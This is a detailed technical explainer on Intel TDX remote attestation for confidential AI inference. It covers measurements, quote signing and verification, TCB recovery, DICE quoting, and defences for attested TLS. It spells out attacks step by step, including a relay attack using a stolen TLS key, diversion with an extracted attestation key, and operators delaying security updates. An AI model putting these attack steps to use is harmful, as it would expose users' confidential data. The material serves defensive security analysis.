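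Harmless changes also alter the registers. Google's machines have a virtual TPM, a software version of a security chip with similar registers. Google leaves the full firmware hash out of the TPM's first register so that firmware updates with no effect on security do not disrupt verification. MRTD does include the firmware, so a customer who checks it needs a new reference value after each firmware change. The benefit is a measurement from the TDX module, whereas Google describes the virtual TPM's measurements as "software-attested".

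Intel's specification has an optional alternative to listing every hash. Software in the domain gives the module a signed statement that links particular measurements to a product number and a security version number. The verifier can then accept any release from that signer that meets a minimum security version. This is much easier to maintain than a list of hashes, but the clinic would have to trust the signer's judgement about every release.

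### Identity, integrity and good behaviour

It is easy to read too much into a matching hash. Four different claims often run together:

- **Identity of code:** the software is the software that the verifier expected.
- **Integrity at load:** nobody altered it between its measurement and its start.
- **Integrity while running:** its code, data and sequence of operations stay as the program defines them until it produces a result.
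- **Good behaviour:** it does what its users want and nothing they would object to.

A verifier with good reference values can use MRTD and the RTMRs to identify the code. Measuring software in private memory before it runs protects its integrity at load. While the software runs, TDX blocks changes from outside the trust domain but not attacks through the software's own inputs. No measurement shows that the software behaves well. In three hard cases, some of these claims hold while others fail.

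| Case | Identity of code | Integrity at load | Integrity while running | Good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A measured program with a serious bug | Yes | Yes | Until someone exploits the bug | Not assured |
| A measured program that loads unmeasured code | Only for the measured part | Only for the measured part | Not assured | Not assured |
| A measured program that logs prompts by design | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, from the clinic's point of view |

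In the first case, an attacker might send the model server a malformed request that exploits a flaw in one of its libraries. The attacker could then replace the weights or copy prompts, and a new quote would still contain the old measurements because nothing had extended a register. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points to recently disclosed flaws in widely used machine learning libraries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) warns that attestation alone cannot guarantee the absence of vulnerabilities or backdoors.

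The second case includes a server that downloads a plug-in after it starts, as well as some model files. Some developers store weights in Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program opens the file, so a measured server may execute instructions from a file that nobody measured. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture measures programs as they load, but Scopelliti and colleagues caution that a file may change between measurement and use, and that the subsystem does not measure everything. A safer design has the measured software refuse anything it cannot check, but the clinic would need someone to confirm from the source code that it does.

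The third case, a server that sends every note to the AI company's office, matters most to the clinic. The measurements match because the logging program is running as written. To discover the logging, someone has to read the source code and check that it produces the measured hash.

### Four attestation levels

Thijsman and colleagues use four attestation levels, taken from Scopelliti and colleagues, to describe how much of a virtual machine's software the evidence covers. The table adds what each level would leave unverified for the clinic.

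| Level | What the evidence covers | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The processor and its confidential computing hardware | Any software could be running inside |
| AL2 | The firmware that protects memory and starts the virtual machine | The kernel could be malicious |
| AL3 | The operating system kernel | The model server could be a different program |
| AL4 | The remaining system software and the applications | The expected model server could have bugs or log prompts |

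The two papers define AL1 and AL2 differently. Thijsman and colleagues put microcode, the processor's internal updatable code, in AL2. Scopelliti and colleagues put it in AL1, reserve AL2 for the virtual machine's own firmware, and use AL0 for no attestation. A supplier that advertises a level should therefore list the components that level covers.

According to Thijsman and colleagues, basic attestation in current deployments mostly covers AL1 and AL2, and only at launch. Such attestation would be of little use to the clinic, because a genuine TDX machine with approved firmware can run any model server.

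AL4 requires protection for the main file system, which holds the applications. The AI company could encrypt this file system and release the key only after an AL3 check succeeds. Scopelliti and colleagues compare a machine that passes AL4 to a trusted dedicated server, whose owner is responsible for security while it runs. In the example, that owner is the AI company, so the clinic still depends on the company even at the highest level.

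### Attesting properties instead of hashes

The clinic may care less about a program's hash than about whether the model that answered is the one that did well on a medical test. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, January 2026) presents a framework for proving such properties of large generative models. Its prototype uses a TDX domain and an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

The framework runs an operation inside the domain, hashes its inputs and outputs, and places the hashes in the report data. If the operation uses the GPU, the evidence also covers the GPU's own attestation. What it hashes depends on the operation:

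- For training, it hashes the dataset, the model's architecture, the training settings, the tokenizer (which converts text into tokens) and the finished model.
- For evaluation, it hashes the model, the tokenizer, the test dataset and the score.
- For a chat, it hashes the model, the tokenizer, the new prompt, the response and the conversation history.

A verifier can link these records through the hashes they share. If the records of the evaluation and the chat contain the same model hash, the clinic knows that the model with the published score wrote the summary, and the AI company doesn't have to reveal its weights.

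Large datasets need a different kind of hash. Training programs often leave the data on disk and read it in random order. The operator controls the disk and could alter a record after someone had hashed it, so PAL\*M hashes each record when the domain reads it. The extend rule would give a different result for every reading order. PAL\*M uses a multiset hash instead, which converts each record to a number and multiplies the numbers together:

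dataset hash = *h*(*d*₁ ‖ 1) × *h*(*d*₂ ‖ 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ ‖ *n*) mod *q*

Here *q* is a 2,048-bit prime and *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the records. Multiplication gives the same product in any order. The framework includes each record's position in what it hashes, so an operator who supplied record 7 when the domain asked for record 12 would change the product.

The measurements compare the same work on the same TDX machine with and without the framework. In the rows that involve a dataset, the data stayed on disk.

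| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Evaluating Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Chat of 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| Single-prompt test with Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Preprocessing 1% of the BookCorpus dataset | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |

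Hashing took about 27 seconds in the single-prompt test and 28 seconds in the chat. Hashing the 15 GB model probably took almost all of that time, since the prompts are short. The delay is reasonable for a long session but far too long for proving one summary at a time. Hashing also slows dataset work considerably, because each record takes about 2.5 milliseconds to hash and only about 4 milliseconds to process.

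When the dataset fitted in the domain's memory, the framework could hash it once with an ordinary hash function, which reduced the added training time to about 0.01%.

The researchers also checked the protocol's design with an automated prover and found that, under their assumptions, an operator could not forge or replay the evidence. These proofs concern how an output relates to its inputs. They do not show that the server kept no copy of the prompt or detect an attacker who takes over software inside the domain after it starts.

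### Tracing an output to the code that produced it

In November 2026, the same group addressed attacks on running software with EVOLVE, the system described in its paper on verifiable output lineage. For example, a user who asks for a large model might want proof that the answer did not come from a cheaper one on the same server.

EVOLVE consists of a compiler step and a monitor. The compiler step modifies the application before deployment so that its memory writes and indirect calls go through the monitor. Writes to temporary local variables are exempt. An indirect call is one whose target is determined while the program runs. The monitor is in the domain's virtual firmware, so the domain's measurements cover it.

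When a request arrives, the monitor stores the input and authorises one operation, such as running a particular model. Only that operation may write to the memory reserved for the output. The monitor keeps four flags, which record whether the operation began, whether it finished, whether all memory writes were allowed and whether all indirect calls were allowed. It places the input, the output and the flags in the report data. The verifier accepts the result only if all four flags equal 1.

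Chantasantitam and colleagues tested EVOLVE with small classifiers on a TDX server. Requests took 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. The worst case took 3.73 times as long. The largest absolute delay was only 1.9 milliseconds, because these models run quickly. Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, so programs that write often and compute little between writes slow down most. The team also proved mathematically that the monitor's basic checks match their specifications, but the proof does not cover the whole monitor.

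The clinic could not use EVOLVE yet. The largest model in the tests was 29 MB, and the prototype supports neither an operating system kernel nor a GPU. NVIDIA's drivers need a kernel, and the monitor cannot observe writes on the GPU. The design also does not address deliberate logging. A server that copied each prompt to a network buffer could still finish with all four flags at 1, because the monitor restricts writes only to the areas it protects.

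Thijsman and colleagues come closer to addressing logging with their two-way confidential virtual machine. It runs each party's code in a separate sandbox, and a manifest lists the components, the channels through which they may exchange data and the outputs each party may receive. The attestation evidence includes the manifest, which nobody can change while the machine runs. If the AI company's component needed a channel to send logs back to the company, the clinic could see that channel in the manifest before sending a note. The prototype runs on AMD SEV-SNP and slows programs by anywhere from a negligible amount to roughly a factor of two, depending mainly on how they use memory. The manifest doesn't control what the data contains, so a component allowed to produce an output could still hide a patient's details in it.

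## How a measurement becomes a signed quote and how it is checked

The measurements are stored in registers on the operator's server, where the clinic cannot read them directly. The server turns them into a quote, a signed statement that the clinic can check on its own computers. On current TDX servers, the processor first authenticates a report that only the same machine can check. A small protected program on that machine then signs the report with a key that can be traced back to Intel.

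### From report to quote

When the clinic asks the AI company's server for evidence, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The clinic sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. Software in the trust domain hashes the nonce together with its own public key. It asks the TDX module for a report and supplies the hash as report data.
3. The module gathers the domain's measurements and attributes, its own hash and version, and the report data. The processor adds an authentication tag.
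4. The domain copies the report into shared memory, and the hypervisor passes it to the quote generation service, a program on the same server.
5. The service gives the report to the quoting enclave, a small program that SGX protects from the rest of the server. The enclave has the processor check the tag.
6. If the tag is correct, the enclave signs the report's contents. The result is the quote, which travels back through the operator's software to the domain and on to the clinic.

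The tag in step 3 has the form

tag = HMAC(*K*, report)

HMAC is a standard function that computes a tag from a message and a secret key, so that any change to the message gives a different tag. The key, *K*, stays inside the processor. According to a description of the Linux driver on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, only the local platform can verify the tag, using the EVERIFYREPORT2 instruction. Intel could not safely give *K* to the clinic, because the same key creates and checks tags, so anyone who held it could forge reports. A signature avoids this problem because the public key that checks it cannot be used to create one.

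According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for cloud operators, the quote generation service can run in the host's operating system or in a separate virtual machine. The operator controls both, but it cannot read or alter the service's quoting enclave, which holds the signing key.

Intel adapted this process from one it designed for SGX, so an operator has to keep SGX enabled for TDX attestation even if no customer runs its own enclaves.

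### Certificates, registration and caching

The quoting enclave generates its own signing key, called the attestation key. An outsider has no reason to accept a key that some program on a rented server has just made up, so a chain of signatures connects it to Intel:

- Intel's root key signs the certificate of an intermediate Intel authority.
- The intermediate authority signs a certificate for the server's provisioning certification key (PCK). This key belongs to one server at one firmware version.
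- A second Intel enclave on the server uses the PCK to sign a statement from the quoting enclave, which contains the hash of the attestation key.
- The attestation key signs the quote.

To get a PCK certificate, the operator must register the server with Intel. At boot, the firmware prepares a platform manifest that describes all the server's processors and contains their shared keys, encrypted so that only Intel's registration service can read them. The service checks from the manifest that the processors are genuine TDX processors and uses the shared keys to generate the certificate.

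In direct registration, Intel stores the manifest, and the operator can later request the certificate by giving only the server's identifier. In indirect registration, the operator keeps the manifest in its own cache and sends it with its requests. Both methods support the full attestation process. A customer who doesn't want Intel to store a server's keys can check the certificate's CachedKeys attribute, which is true after direct registration.

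The operator has to register a server again after adding or replacing a processor, resetting SGX or losing the shared keys. The same applies after security updates to the platform's firmware, but not after updates to the TDX module alone. The quote contains the module's version, while the PCK certificate contains the versions of the firmware beneath it.

The verifier also needs collateral from Intel: revocation lists, the current version requirements and the identity of the genuine quoting enclave. Intel's terms forbid production systems from requesting this collateral again for every quote, so they must use a caching service, and Intel publishes an open-source one. The operator needs a cache of PCK certificates to generate quotes, and the verifier needs a cache of collateral to check them. The clinic could run its own cache on an ordinary computer without TDX support.

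Each piece of collateral has a nextUpdate date, after which the verifier should stop using it. Intel currently sets this date to 30 days after download, but the guide's sample revocation list for the root key has encoded dates from April 2023 to April 2024. A verifier should therefore read the date on every item instead of assuming 30 days.

### The verifier's checks

Intel leaves the choice of checks to whoever verifies the quote. A thorough verifier does the following and rejects the quote at the first failure:

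1. **Signature chain.** Check each certificate from the PCK up to Intel's root, using a copy of the root obtained beforehand. Check that the PCK signed the quoting enclave's statement and that the statement contains the hash of the attestation key. Check the quote's signature with the attestation key.
2. **Revocation.** Check that none of the certificates is on a revocation list and that the lists have not expired.
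3. **Quoting enclave.** Compare the enclave's identity and version with the Intel-signed description of the genuine one.
4. **Platform version.** Compare the firmware versions in the PCK certificate and the module version in the quote with Intel's version data, and obtain a status.
5. **Module identity.** Check that Intel signed the TDX module, and compare the module's hash with a list of known releases if the policy requires particular ones.
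6. **Attributes.** Check that debug is off and that the other security settings have the expected values.
7. **Measurements.** Compare MRTD with its reference value. Replay the event log, compare the results with the RTMRs, and compare each logged digest with its own reference value.
8. **Report data.** Compute the hash of the nonce and the server's public key, and compare it with the report data.

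The first five checks establish that the quote came from a genuine Intel platform in a known condition. They would succeed for any software, including an attacker's program running on a rented TDX machine. Only comparing the measurements connects the quote to the AI company's model server. The clinic uses the report data to confirm that the quote is recent and to tie it to a particular connection.

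### Version statuses and TCB recovery

Intel's version data is a list of levels, with the newest first. Each level has a status and a minimum version for every component. The verifier goes down the list and stops at the first level where the platform meets every minimum, so one old component is enough to lower the status of the whole platform.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | Every component meets the current requirements |
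| SWHardeningNeeded | The platform is current, but software inside the protected environment may need its own defence against a known flaw |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The platform is current, but the operator may need to change a setting |
| OutOfDate | At least one component lacks a security update |
| Revoked | Intel no longer considers this version trustworthy |

Two further statuses combine a configuration warning with one of the others. Intel has also added a result for TDX called TD_RELAUNCH_ADVISED, which means that the TDX module is current but the trust domain started under an older one. An attacker could have tampered with the domain before the update, so the safest response is to start a new domain and attest it again.

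These statuses change when Intel carries out a TCB recovery. In each recovery, Intel releases fixed components, operators install them, and Intel publishes new version data that gives unpatched servers a lower status. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* numbers the recoveries and gives two dates for each. On the first, the day Intel discloses the flaws, verifiers can request the "early" edition of the new version data. On the second, 12 months later, the same data becomes the default.

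This delay applies to the fix for the flaw that lets a hostile host switch on debug after attestation. Intel released the fix in round 21, on 10 February 2026. On fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors, that round requires version 1.5.24 of the TDX module. The new data becomes the default on 10 February 2027. Until then, a verifier that doesn't specifically request it applies round 20, which requires only version 1.5.16, so in December 2026 a server that still has the debug flaw can receive the status UpToDate.

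In September 2024, Fortanix, which sells confidential computing software, pointed out to Intel that an operator could put off security updates for a year after disclosure without the customer being able to tell. Intel responded by publishing TCB evaluation data numbers, which correspond to the recovery rounds and let verifiers distinguish editions of the version data. The clinic should request the early edition and reject collateral with a lower number, particularly if the collateral comes from the operator's cache.

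The 30-day expiry date does not solve this problem, because default data that Intel signs today can still contain the requirements of round 20. The expiry date limits how long an operator can keep using collateral that Intel has replaced, such as a revocation list that lacks a newly revoked server.

Some delay is defensible because firmware updates reach operators through the server's manufacturer and may require a restart, and an operator with thousands of machines cannot install them all in a day. Delay is much harder to justify for round 21, which requires only a new TDX module, because operators with suitable hypervisors can install one without a restart. A year is far too long to wait to fix a published flaw that exposes a customer's memory.

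A relying party that accepts OutOfDate risks trusting forged measurements as well as leaking data. Some past flaws in the TDX module let an attacker forge a domain's measurements. If the module may have such a flaw, the verifier can't rely on the measurements in the quote, even if they match the expected values. Accepting an outdated platform is safe only if someone has read the relevant advisories and found that they do not apply.

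Verifiers that automate this judgement need current software. Intel's verification library can report the advisories that affect a platform, but versions before 1.24 (released in late 2025) could omit those for the TDX module. The status itself was correct, but a policy that accepted OutOfDate whenever the advisory list contained nothing serious could have approved a vulnerable server.

### A policy for the clinic

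The clinic can write its requirements down before it sends the first note. A short policy might read:

- Accept only TDX quotes that lead to the Intel root certificate we installed ourselves.
- Fetch the early edition of Intel's collateral every day. Reject expired or revoked items.
- Accept only the status UpToDate.
- Require debug and migration to be off.
- Accept only measurements on the AI company's current release list, after our reviewer has approved that release.
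- Use a new nonce each time, and reject any quote that takes more than one minute to arrive.
- If any check fails or no quote arrives, send no notes and alert the administrator.

Intel's attestation software includes an appraisal engine that can apply such rules automatically. The rule on status will sometimes interrupt the service, because the operator may need several days to install an update. Summaries of patient notes can usually wait that long. A hospital that relied on the model in emergencies might allow a short grace period and name a person to decide whether each new flaw is tolerable.

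Suppose the clinic receives two quotes, both from genuine servers running the AI company's approved release:

| Check | First quote | Second quote |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates, revocation and signature | Valid | Valid |
| Quoting enclave and TDX module | Genuine | Genuine |
| Status under the early edition | UpToDate | UpToDate |
| Debug | Off | **On** |
| Migration | Off | Off |
| MRTD and RTMRs | Match | Match |
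| Report data | Matches the new nonce and key | Matches the new nonce and key |
| Decision | Send the notes | Send nothing |

The second quote is accurate and validly signed. Its measurements match because MRTD covers the domain's initial contents but not its attributes, so the same software produces the same hash whether debug is on or off. With debug on, the operator can read every note. The clinic would still have sent the notes if the verification software had reported only "signature valid, measurements match".

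### What the operator can withhold and why it cannot forge

The operator's software takes part in nearly every step, as the table shows.

| Step | Where it happens | What a hostile operator can do | What prevents forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the report | TDX module and processor | Stop the domain from running | The operator cannot alter the module or read the key *K* |
| Carrying the report and the quote | Hypervisor and host | Drop, delay or replay them | The tag and signature reveal changes, and the nonce reveals replays |
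| Signing the quote | Quoting enclave on the host | Switch off the service | SGX hides the attestation key |
| Registering the server | Host and Intel's service | Fail to register it | Intel certifies only processors it recognises |
| Supplying collateral | The operator's cache, if the clinic uses it | Supply older data that has not expired | Intel's signature protects the contents |
| Checking the quote | The clinic's computer | Nothing | The clinic runs its own verifier |

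The operator gains very little by withholding a quote. The clinic treats a missing quote as a failed check, so the only effect is to deny a service that the operator could have switched off anyway. Delaying the quote is slightly more useful to an attacker, because the domain's condition can change after the processor creates the report. The clinic uses the nonce to limit this delay. If it chose the nonce at 10:00:00 and the quote arrived at 10:00:20, the processor must have created the report within those 20 seconds.

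To forge a quote, the operator would have to change the measurements before the processor authenticates them, get the quoting enclave to sign a false report, or obtain one of the private keys in the chain. Someone who controls only the server's ordinary software should not be able to do any of these, provided that the TDX module and the SGX enclaves have no exploitable flaws and nobody has extracted a signing key from a machine in their physical possession. A key from any one genuine server could be enough, because most verifiers accept every server that Intel has certified. Intel could revoke that server's certificate, but only after it learned of the theft.

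The clinic also has to trust Intel. Whoever controls Intel's root or intermediate signing key could certify a machine that has no TDX protection, and that machine's quotes would pass the first four checks. The clinic would still depend on Intel if it used an independent verification service, because that service would use the same root.

### The formal proof of 2021 and its assumptions

*Demystifying Attestation in Intel Trust Domain Extensions via Formal Verification* (Sardar, Musaev and Fetzer, 2021) checks part of the argument against forgery mathematically. It models the attestation protocol in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on protocols and can prove that none exist in a given model. Writing the model exposed several subtle discrepancies in Intel's specifications, which the researchers had to resolve before they could prove anything.

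Automated proofs have established two properties of TDX attestation. A secret sent to an attested domain stays confidential, and an attacker cannot get a verifier to accept a report that no genuine domain produced. The proofs assume an attacker who has full control of the network and can read, block, alter and replay every message.

The model also assumes that the cryptography is perfect, the private keys stay private, and the trusted hardware and software follow the specification. It therefore cannot be used to find a programming mistake in the TDX module, a side channel or an extracted key. The specification it describes predates the sale of the first TDX processors.

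These assumptions have since failed in practice. The live migration flaw let an operator create false measurements, and the signing protocol would have passed them on unchanged. The proof is good evidence that the messages fit together securely, but the reviews of the module's code are more relevant to whether a clinic should believe a quote today. However, the two most recent reviews did not cover the quoting enclave.

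### Signing quotes after SGX

On 9 October 2026, Intel announced that it would discontinue SGX. Tom's Hardware reported that the Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to include it and that Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s (*Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, 2026). Diamond Rapids should go on sale in 2027, according to Roach (*Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*, 2026). Later processors will not have SGX, so they will be unable to run the current quoting enclave.

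According to Antipov's (2026) account of the announcement in *Конец эпохи SGX* ("The End of the SGX Era"), Intel plans to improve TDX attestation and has published advice on moving SGX applications to TDX. Antipov does not mention what will sign TDX quotes on the later processors.

Intel's engineers had proposed a replacement four months earlier. *Enable DICE-based TDX Quoting Extension* (Xu, 2026) proposes changes to Linux that let the TDX module produce quotes itself, which Xu writes "replaces SGX-based attestation". The TDX module is therefore the likely signer after Diamond Rapids, although the proposal does not commit Intel to using this method on any particular processor.

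The method uses the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a framework from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. In DICE, a device starts with a secret built into its hardware, and each layer of software computes a new secret for the next one:

next secret = *F*(current secret, hash of the next layer's code)

*F* is a one-way function. Each layer derives its keys from its secret, so altered code gets different keys and cannot sign as the original. Each layer also certifies the next, which gives the verifier a chain of certificates from the hardware to the software that signed the quote. The standard is still developing, and the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026) was a draft for public comment in July.

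For TDX, the change would simplify the chain. Each quote would contain all of its own attestation evidence, so the operator would no longer need a separate quoting service or have to contact Intel for a certificate before the server could produce quotes. The quoting enclave would no longer be part of the trusted computing base. The TDX module would sign the quotes instead, although it is already large and has a history of serious flaws. Customers have to trust the module for the measurements anyway, so the change probably benefits them, but the new signing code will need a thorough review.

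The operator could still withhold quotes. Edgecombe (2026), another Intel engineer, explained on the Linux mailing list that requests will continue to pass through the host. This lets existing trust domains keep using the same interface, and it lets the host handle requests one at a time so that no single domain can monopolise the limited hardware resource that quoting uses.

DICE quotes are also larger. Linux developers had already enlarged the space that a trust domain reserves for a quote to 128 KB. In July 2026 they discussed making it adjustable because, according to the message Edgecombe replied to, certificate chains that can resist quantum computers are roughly 10 to 15 times as large as conventional ones.

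The two methods are likely to coexist for years. Fang (2026), who wrote much of the new code, notes that a server without DICE quoting can fall back on the SGX enclave. The clinic's verifier will eventually have to accept both kinds of quote. Its rules on debug, measurements and report data can stay the same, but it will need new rules for the certificate chain. If it still requires a genuine quoting enclave, it will reject every server that has moved to DICE.

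## Tying the evidence to a connection and to the release of keys

A quote that passes every check on measurements and versions proves that a genuine trust domain running the expected software exists somewhere, but not that the clinic is connected to it. Flashbots' *The Evolution of Remote Attested TLS* describes attestation alone as providing "only the 'what' but not the 'who'". The operator's software carries every quote, so an attacker could obtain a valid one from the AI company's real server and present it from another machine.

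The AI company faces the same problem when it sends a domain the key to its weights. Both parties solve it with the quote's 64 bytes of report data.

### What the nonce and the public key each contribute

A nonce rules out old quotes, but an attacker can forward the nonce to the real trust domain and pass the new quote back to the clinic. The clinic would then hold a recent quote from a machine it isn't connected to.

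To tie the quote to the connection, the domain generates a key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory and puts a hash of the public key in the report data. When the clinic connects, the server has to sign something with the private key, which an attacker who has only copied the quote cannot do. Without a nonce, however, an old quote would still match the key for as long as the domain used it, even if the server's condition had changed since.

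Most designs therefore combine the two:

report data = *H*(public key ‖ nonce)

Cocos AI, a system for running AI jobs in confidential virtual machines, uses SHA3-512 for *H*, according to its developers (Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, *TLS and TEEs*). The hash is exactly 64 bytes long, so it fills the field. The protection depends on the private key never leaving the domain, so whoever reviews the measured software should check that it cannot export the key.

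### Three ways to combine attestation with TLS

TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, opens each connection with an exchange called a handshake. In simplified form:

1. The client picks a secret number *x* and sends *g*ˣ.
2. The server picks a secret number *y* and sends *g*ʸ. Both sides can now compute *g*ˣʸ, but an eavesdropper cannot.
3. The server sends its certificate and signs the messages so far with the certificate's private key.
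4. Both sides confirm the exchange and derive the keys that encrypt the application's data.

The server therefore uses one secret, *y*, to compute the encryption keys and another, the certificate's private key, to prove its identity. Someone who steals only the certificate's key can impersonate the server in new connections but cannot decrypt connections to the real server.

Attested TLS adds a quote before, during or after this handshake. The table follows the classification in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, March 2026), including the attacks known at that time.

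| When the domain obtains the quote | Main change it requires | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Special certificates that contain the quote | Replay, diversion |
| During the handshake | Changes to the TLS exchange | Diversion, relay |
| After the handshake | An application that waits for the quote before it sends data | None |

Intel published an influential design of the first kind, RA-TLS, in 2018. Most public certificate authorities won't sign certificates with such additions, so many developers let the server sign its own. A quote made during the handshake can include the client's nonce, which prevents replay. Cocos AI belongs with the designs that make the quote during the handshake, even though it puts the quote in a certificate, because it creates a new certificate and quote for every connection.

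### Diversion to another machine

In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the clinic's connection to a machine that the attacker controls and that can still pass attestation. An attacker who has extracted the attestation key from one TDX server can sign a quote containing the AI company's measurements and any report data. That server could be anywhere in the world, since the clinic accepts every server that Intel has certified.

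Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, trace the problem to designs that send attestation evidence in place of an ordinary certificate. In these designs, the client learns what software the server runs but doesn't check whose server it is, so one compromised machine could undermine every connection that uses them.

If the clinic also required an ordinary certificate for the AI company's domain name, the attacker would need that certificate's private key too. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes evidence of who owns the machine as another defence.

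### Relay from a genuine machine

A relay attack uses a genuine quote from the AI company's real trust domain. The attacker could be the operator, who controls the network around the server. Suppose the operator has also obtained the private key that the domain uses to sign the handshake:

1. The clinic opens a connection and sends a nonce and *g*ˣ. The operator intercepts the message.
2. The operator opens its own connection to the trust domain and forwards the nonce.
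3. The domain returns a genuine quote, whose report data contains the hash of its public key and the clinic's nonce.
4. The operator picks its own secret number *a*, sends *g*ᵃ to the clinic with the genuine quote, and signs this handshake with the stolen key.
5. The clinic checks the signature, measurements, nonce and public key. They all match.
6. The clinic sends a patient note, encrypted with keys that come from *g*ˣᵃ. The operator decrypts it, sends it on to the domain over the other connection and returns the summary.

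The clinic gets a correct summary from the correct model, so nothing looks wrong.

If the report data contained only the nonce, the operator could sign step 4 with its own key, without stealing anything. Adding the public key to the report data makes the attack much harder, but the design fails if the private key leaks.

The relay attack matters even though an operator that can steal a key from protected memory may be able to steal the notes directly. A key is short and software uses it in a predictable calculation, so it is an easier target for side channels than a page of text. A key can also leak without an attack on memory, for example if a faulty random number generator produces a predictable one or the AI company's software loads the key from outside the domain.

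The risk of key extraction also depends on how long the key stays in use. Cocos AI generates a new key after the client's first message, so the operator has to extract it while the clinic waits for the handshake to finish. The clinic limits that time by rejecting quotes that take more than a minute. A design that used the same key for months would give the operator that long to extract it.

### The formal analysis

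Sardar of TU Dresden, Dubeyko of IBM and Jacquet of the University of Namur modelled attestation during the handshake in ProVerif, a protocol checker that Sardar had earlier used on TDX attestation. Their slides, *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (2026), list seven candidates for the report data, and the researchers found relay attacks on all of them. Four candidates are single items: the random number that every TLS client sends, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key and a value computed from the client's first message. The other three are combinations of these.

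The property they tested is simple to state. Suppose the client accepts a piece of evidence in a connection with secret *s*, and the genuine server issued the same evidence in a connection with secret *t*. The evidence is bound to the connection if this always implies

*s* = *t*

In the relay above, *s* comes from the clinic's connection to the operator and *t* from the operator's connection to the domain, so they differ. The researchers tested the property at three levels, each implying the ones before it: the shared value *g*ˣʸ, the key that encrypts the client's part of the handshake, and the key that encrypts the client's application data. The clinic needs the third level, because that key protects its notes.

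Miladinovic and colleagues, whose own product was among those analysed, acknowledge that no existing implementation reached even the first level. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attestation during the handshake can reach the second level at most. The server sends its quote before the handshake has produced the application key, so the quote cannot depend on that key.

The attacker in this analysis controls the network and, for the designs that include a public key, also holds the matching private key. The analysis therefore shows that once this private key leaks, checking the quote gives the client no further protection against impersonation. It does not show that an operator can read the traffic of any of these products today.

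The affected implementations include Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast (which runs containers in confidential virtual machines), a proof of concept hosted by the Confidential Computing Consortium, and Meta's Private Processing.

### What CVE-2026-33697 covers

The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* describes a vulnerability in Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 through 0.8.2, on both TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. According to the entry, an attacker must first extract the temporary TLS private key through physical access, a side channel or a transient execution attack (which exploits work that a processor does in advance and then discards). No patch existed when the entry appeared on 26 March 2026.

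MITRE's official record, *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), rates the severity 7.5 out of 10 and the attack's complexity as high. A US government assessment added to the record the next day recorded no known exploitation. The record's description lists version 0.8.2 as affected, but its machine-readable field covers only earlier versions, so an automated scanner could miss 0.8.2.

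The identifier does not cover TDX, TLS or the other affected products. This is easy to miss in press coverage such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), which mentions the CVE alongside Meta's service and Contrast. Edgeless Systems published its own advisory for Contrast in July, with a severity of 7.4.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), makes a more sweeping case, urging developers to abandon attestation during the handshake. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, and represents its authors' position, not an IETF consensus.

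The draft compares the CVE's score of 7.5 with lower scores for hardware attacks, such as 2.5 for TDXdown, and concludes that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is not very informative, because different organisations assigned the scores and because the relay attack on Cocos AI starts with a stolen key, which an attacker might need one of those hardware attacks to obtain.

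The draft's record of what developers did is stronger evidence that the problem is real. The proof of concept's maintainers archived it in July 2026, and the main IETF proposal for attestation during the handshake was withdrawn a day later. Privasys, another supplier, archived its implementation in September and moved to attestation after the handshake.

### Whether the hardware failed

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) replies to headlines that called confidential computing broken. Van Lare, vice-president of engineering at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, argues that the researchers broke one way of combining attestation with a connection, not the hardware or attestation itself. The argument is correct, because the quote in the relay attack is genuine and accurately describes the domain that produced it. The clinic wrongly infers from the quote who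 is at the other end of the connection.

Van Lare recommends attesting each machine first, giving a shared secret only to machines that pass, and then using that secret to set up the connection. This can work, but the secret's delivery needs the same kind of binding to ensure that it reaches the right machine. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could still pass the first check and receive the secret, so Van Lare's claim that diversion becomes impossible is too strong.

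### Binding the quote to a finished connection

The most promising remedy is to request the quote after the handshake. TLS lets both ends of a connection compute an extra value, called exported keying material, from the connection's secrets. The domain puts this value in the report data, and the clinic compares it with the value it computed itself.

In the relay attack, the clinic shares the value *E*₁ with the operator, and the operator shares a different value, *E*₂, with the domain. The domain's quote contains *E*₂, but the clinic expects *E*₁, so it rejects the quote before sending a note. The stolen signing key does not help the operator, because the measured software in the domain requests a quote only for its own connection. A matching value also shows that the quote is recent, because the clinic contributed a new secret to the handshake.

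An attacker with a stolen attestation key could still sign a false quote containing *E*₁. The server's ordinary certificate defends against this, and the clinic can continue to check it because this method leaves the TLS handshake unchanged.

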